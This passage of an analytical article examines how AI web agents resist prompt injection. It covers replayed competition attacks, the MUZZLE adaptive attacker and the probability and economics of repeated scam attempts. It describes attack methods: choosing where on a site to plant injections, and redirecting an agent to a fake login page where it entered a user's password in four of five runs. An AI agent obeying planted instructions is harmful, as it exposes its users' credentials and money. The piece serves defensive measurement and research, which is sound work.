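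After the competition, the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. An attacker who can beat the most robust agent therefore has a good chance against the others, but practising on a weak model does little to prepare an attacker for a strong one.

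The replay also shows that a fixed test can mislead. None of the Qwen attacks worked on Opus, even though people had beaten it in 13 scenarios. GPT-5.6's perfect result on replayed human attacks could be misleading in the same way.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, highlights the same results in its own account, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. These include at least one successful attack on every model and the one-way transfer of attacks from robust models to weaker ones. CAISI contributed to the method of analysis, so its account isn't an independent check. CAISI argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences.

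### MUZZLE: an adaptive attacker for web agents

Few of the competition's scenarios involved web pages, and participants had to use the injection point they were given. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that also chooses where on a website to place its injection. It first watches the agent carry out an ordinary task and notes which parts of each page the agent reads. It then ranks the places where an outsider could post, such as comments or replies to a listing, writes an injection for the best one and runs the agent again. MUZZLE tries another place if the agent never saw the injection, and rewrites the injection if the agent saw it but ignored it.

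The tests ran on private copies of a code-hosting site, a forum, a classified advertising site and a database tool. An agent running GPT-4o adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of 55 runs and completed it in 18. Across three models and two scaffolds, Syros and colleagues count 44 completed attacks. That equals the total number of successful runs in their results, so MUZZLE may have found fewer than 44 different tricks. One typical success took about 15 minutes, including resetting the websites.

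The team then chose one goal on each of three sites, picking only goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, and ran each attack ten times. The attacks succeeded in 26 of 30 runs (86.7%), compared with 6 of 30 for the fixed templates of an earlier benchmark. The 86.7% therefore measures how reliably a known attack works again, not how likely MUZZLE is to find one. The agents used older models and had no special defences against injection, so the rates would probably be lower for a current product.

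One of MUZZLE's attacks resembles a scam page. GPT-4o hesitated when an injection directly told it to reveal the user's login details. MUZZLE instead used an injected instruction to send the agent to a fake page, which presented a login as a check needed to finish the user's task. The agent entered the username and password in four of five runs. Training an agent only to refuse suspicious orders might not have prevented this, because the page obtained the password through a false claim.

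### Why a success rate of 0.5% can be too high

A rate of 0.5% means that one attempt in 200 works. If an attacker makes n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. After 1,000 attempts, it is more than 99%. At 1.1%, Opus 4.5's rate in the scenarios with a graphical interface, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 67%.

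Reducing p helps. If p were 0.05%, the attacker would need about 1,000 attempts, ten times as many, for the same 39% chance. But a developer can't establish such a low rate with a small test. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, commented in June on a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed. If those attempts had been independent and equally good, the result would rule out a rate above about 0.05% with 95% confidence. Willison cautioned that they may not represent a better attacker. He thought the laboratories' training had made injection much harder, but still advised against using agents where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

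### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one doesn't affect the next. Real attacks break both assumptions, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low.

Suppose an agent never fails in 90% of situations but has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt in the other 10%. Its average failure rate is 0.5% per attempt. If every situation had that rate, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. But an attacker who is limited to one random situation has only about a 10% chance, because repeated attempts are useless in most situations. An attacker who can identify a vulnerable situation has a more than 99% chance. Opus 4.5's results were somewhat like this, with no successful attacks in 24 of the 37 scenarios.

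Attackers also learn from failure. In Nasr's search and in MUZZLE, each attempt is based on the result of the last one, so the hundredth should be more likely to succeed than the first.

The most serious problem for a widely used agent is that all its users run the same model. A fake shop that deceives one copy of the agent may therefore deceive every copy that visits, whereas a human customer may notice something odd even if the previous one didn't. In an extreme case, 199 of a scammer's 200 pages fool no copy and one fools every copy. The average success rate is only 0.5%, but the scammer can test all 200 pages on a private copy of the agent and publish only the one that works.

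Real agents aren't quite so uniform. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had already succeeded against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, and MUZZLE's attacks worked again more often. Both tests repeated the same task under nearly the same conditions. Real users make different requests and have different saved information, so a page might work less consistently on the web. ScamWorld can't show how consistently scam pages work, because each model attempted each task only once.

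A successful method can also work beyond a single page. In the competition, a group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. But reusing one model also helps the developer, who can retrain it once after finding a page that fools the agent and protect every user, which is impossible with human customers.

### Who gains from each new round

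This evidence may mean that each round of training makes successful attacks harder to find and require more resources. Even training on prepared attacks raised the median number of attempts needed against Llama from 14 to 37. A developer that trains its own attacker also has advantages that a criminal lacks. OpenAI's attacker used as much computing power as a major training run, and it often had access to the probability of each word in the defender's response, which helps it tell whether an attack is getting closer to working. The developer can also keep attacking its own agent after release and update it, as OpenAI did with Atlas after its attacker found a new class of injection. Wallace and colleagues expect the process to reinforce itself, because a more robust defender forces the next attacker to find better attacks, which provide better training data.

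Even public attacks can help the developer, because they can become training data for the next version. The competition's organisers gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models.

The opposite reading is that the robustness won't last, because a developer has to protect against every kind of attack, while a scammer needs only one that works. Training covers the attacks that the developer's adversary model finds, and the scammer can look for others. The scammer can also wait for the release, practise privately on the finished agent and use automated tools such as MUZZLE, which should improve along with the models that run them. Wallace and colleagues themselves describe robustness as far from solved.

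Further training against scam pages may not make the scammer's work any harder unless the agent learns to check evidence outside the page, because a perfect copy of an honest shop contains no sign of fraud.

The disagreement is partly about whether attacks remain profitable. Suppose each attempt costs a scammer $0.10 (an invented figure) and the agent pays $150 for the headphones. At a success rate of 0.5%, the scammer spends an average of $20 per success and makes a profit. At 0.05%, the average rises to $200 and the scammer loses money. This supports the first reading, since an attack that is still possible may no longer be worthwhile.

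Now suppose the scammer can reuse the successful page, and it deceives 50 agents before the developer or the hosting company reacts. The $200 spent finding the page works out to $4 per victim, which makes the scam very profitable. The developer can make such pages harder to find, or detect and block them sooner. A success rate measured before release shows only how hard they are to find.

### What outsiders would have to measure

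Testing either reading would require comparing successive versions of an agent to see how much an attacker spends per success against each one, and whether that amount rises faster than attack tools become cheaper. Outsiders should measure this, because a developer's own attacker may share blind spots with the agent it trained.

At the competition's published success rates, participants needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus 4.5 and 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The $40,000 prize pool works out at less than $5 per successful attack across all the models, though this leaves out most of the value of the participants' time. These figures compare different companies' models at one moment, but the organisers also replayed old attacks against a later model, Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. That suggests progress, but part of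 the gap arises because the set included attacks people had developed against the older model, and nobody had tried to adapt any of them to the newer one.

Repeated competitions could provide better evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round. This keeps the test current, but makes it hard to tell whether a lower attack success rate comes from a better model, harder scenarios or less skilled participants.

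Including an older model in each new round would help. Participants would attack the old and new versions in the same scenarios, without knowing which was which, and the organisers would record how many attempts and how much time and computing power each success took. Participants would have to develop new attacks on both versions, since the laboratories may have trained on earlier attacks. The organisers should then rerun each successful attack many times, because a page that works once in 100 visits is much less useful to a scammer than one that works every time.

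If the cost per success rose with each version, even for skilled attackers with current tools, that would support the first reading. If it stayed level or fell, developers would probably be blocking known attacks while leaving others just as easy to find. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on production agents. This kind of contest can measure the cost of beating a complete product, whereas the 2025 competition tested models without their filters. Both contests concern planted instructions, so measuring the cost of a successful fake store would require a separate contest in which participants build deceptive shops and the agents spend only simulated money.
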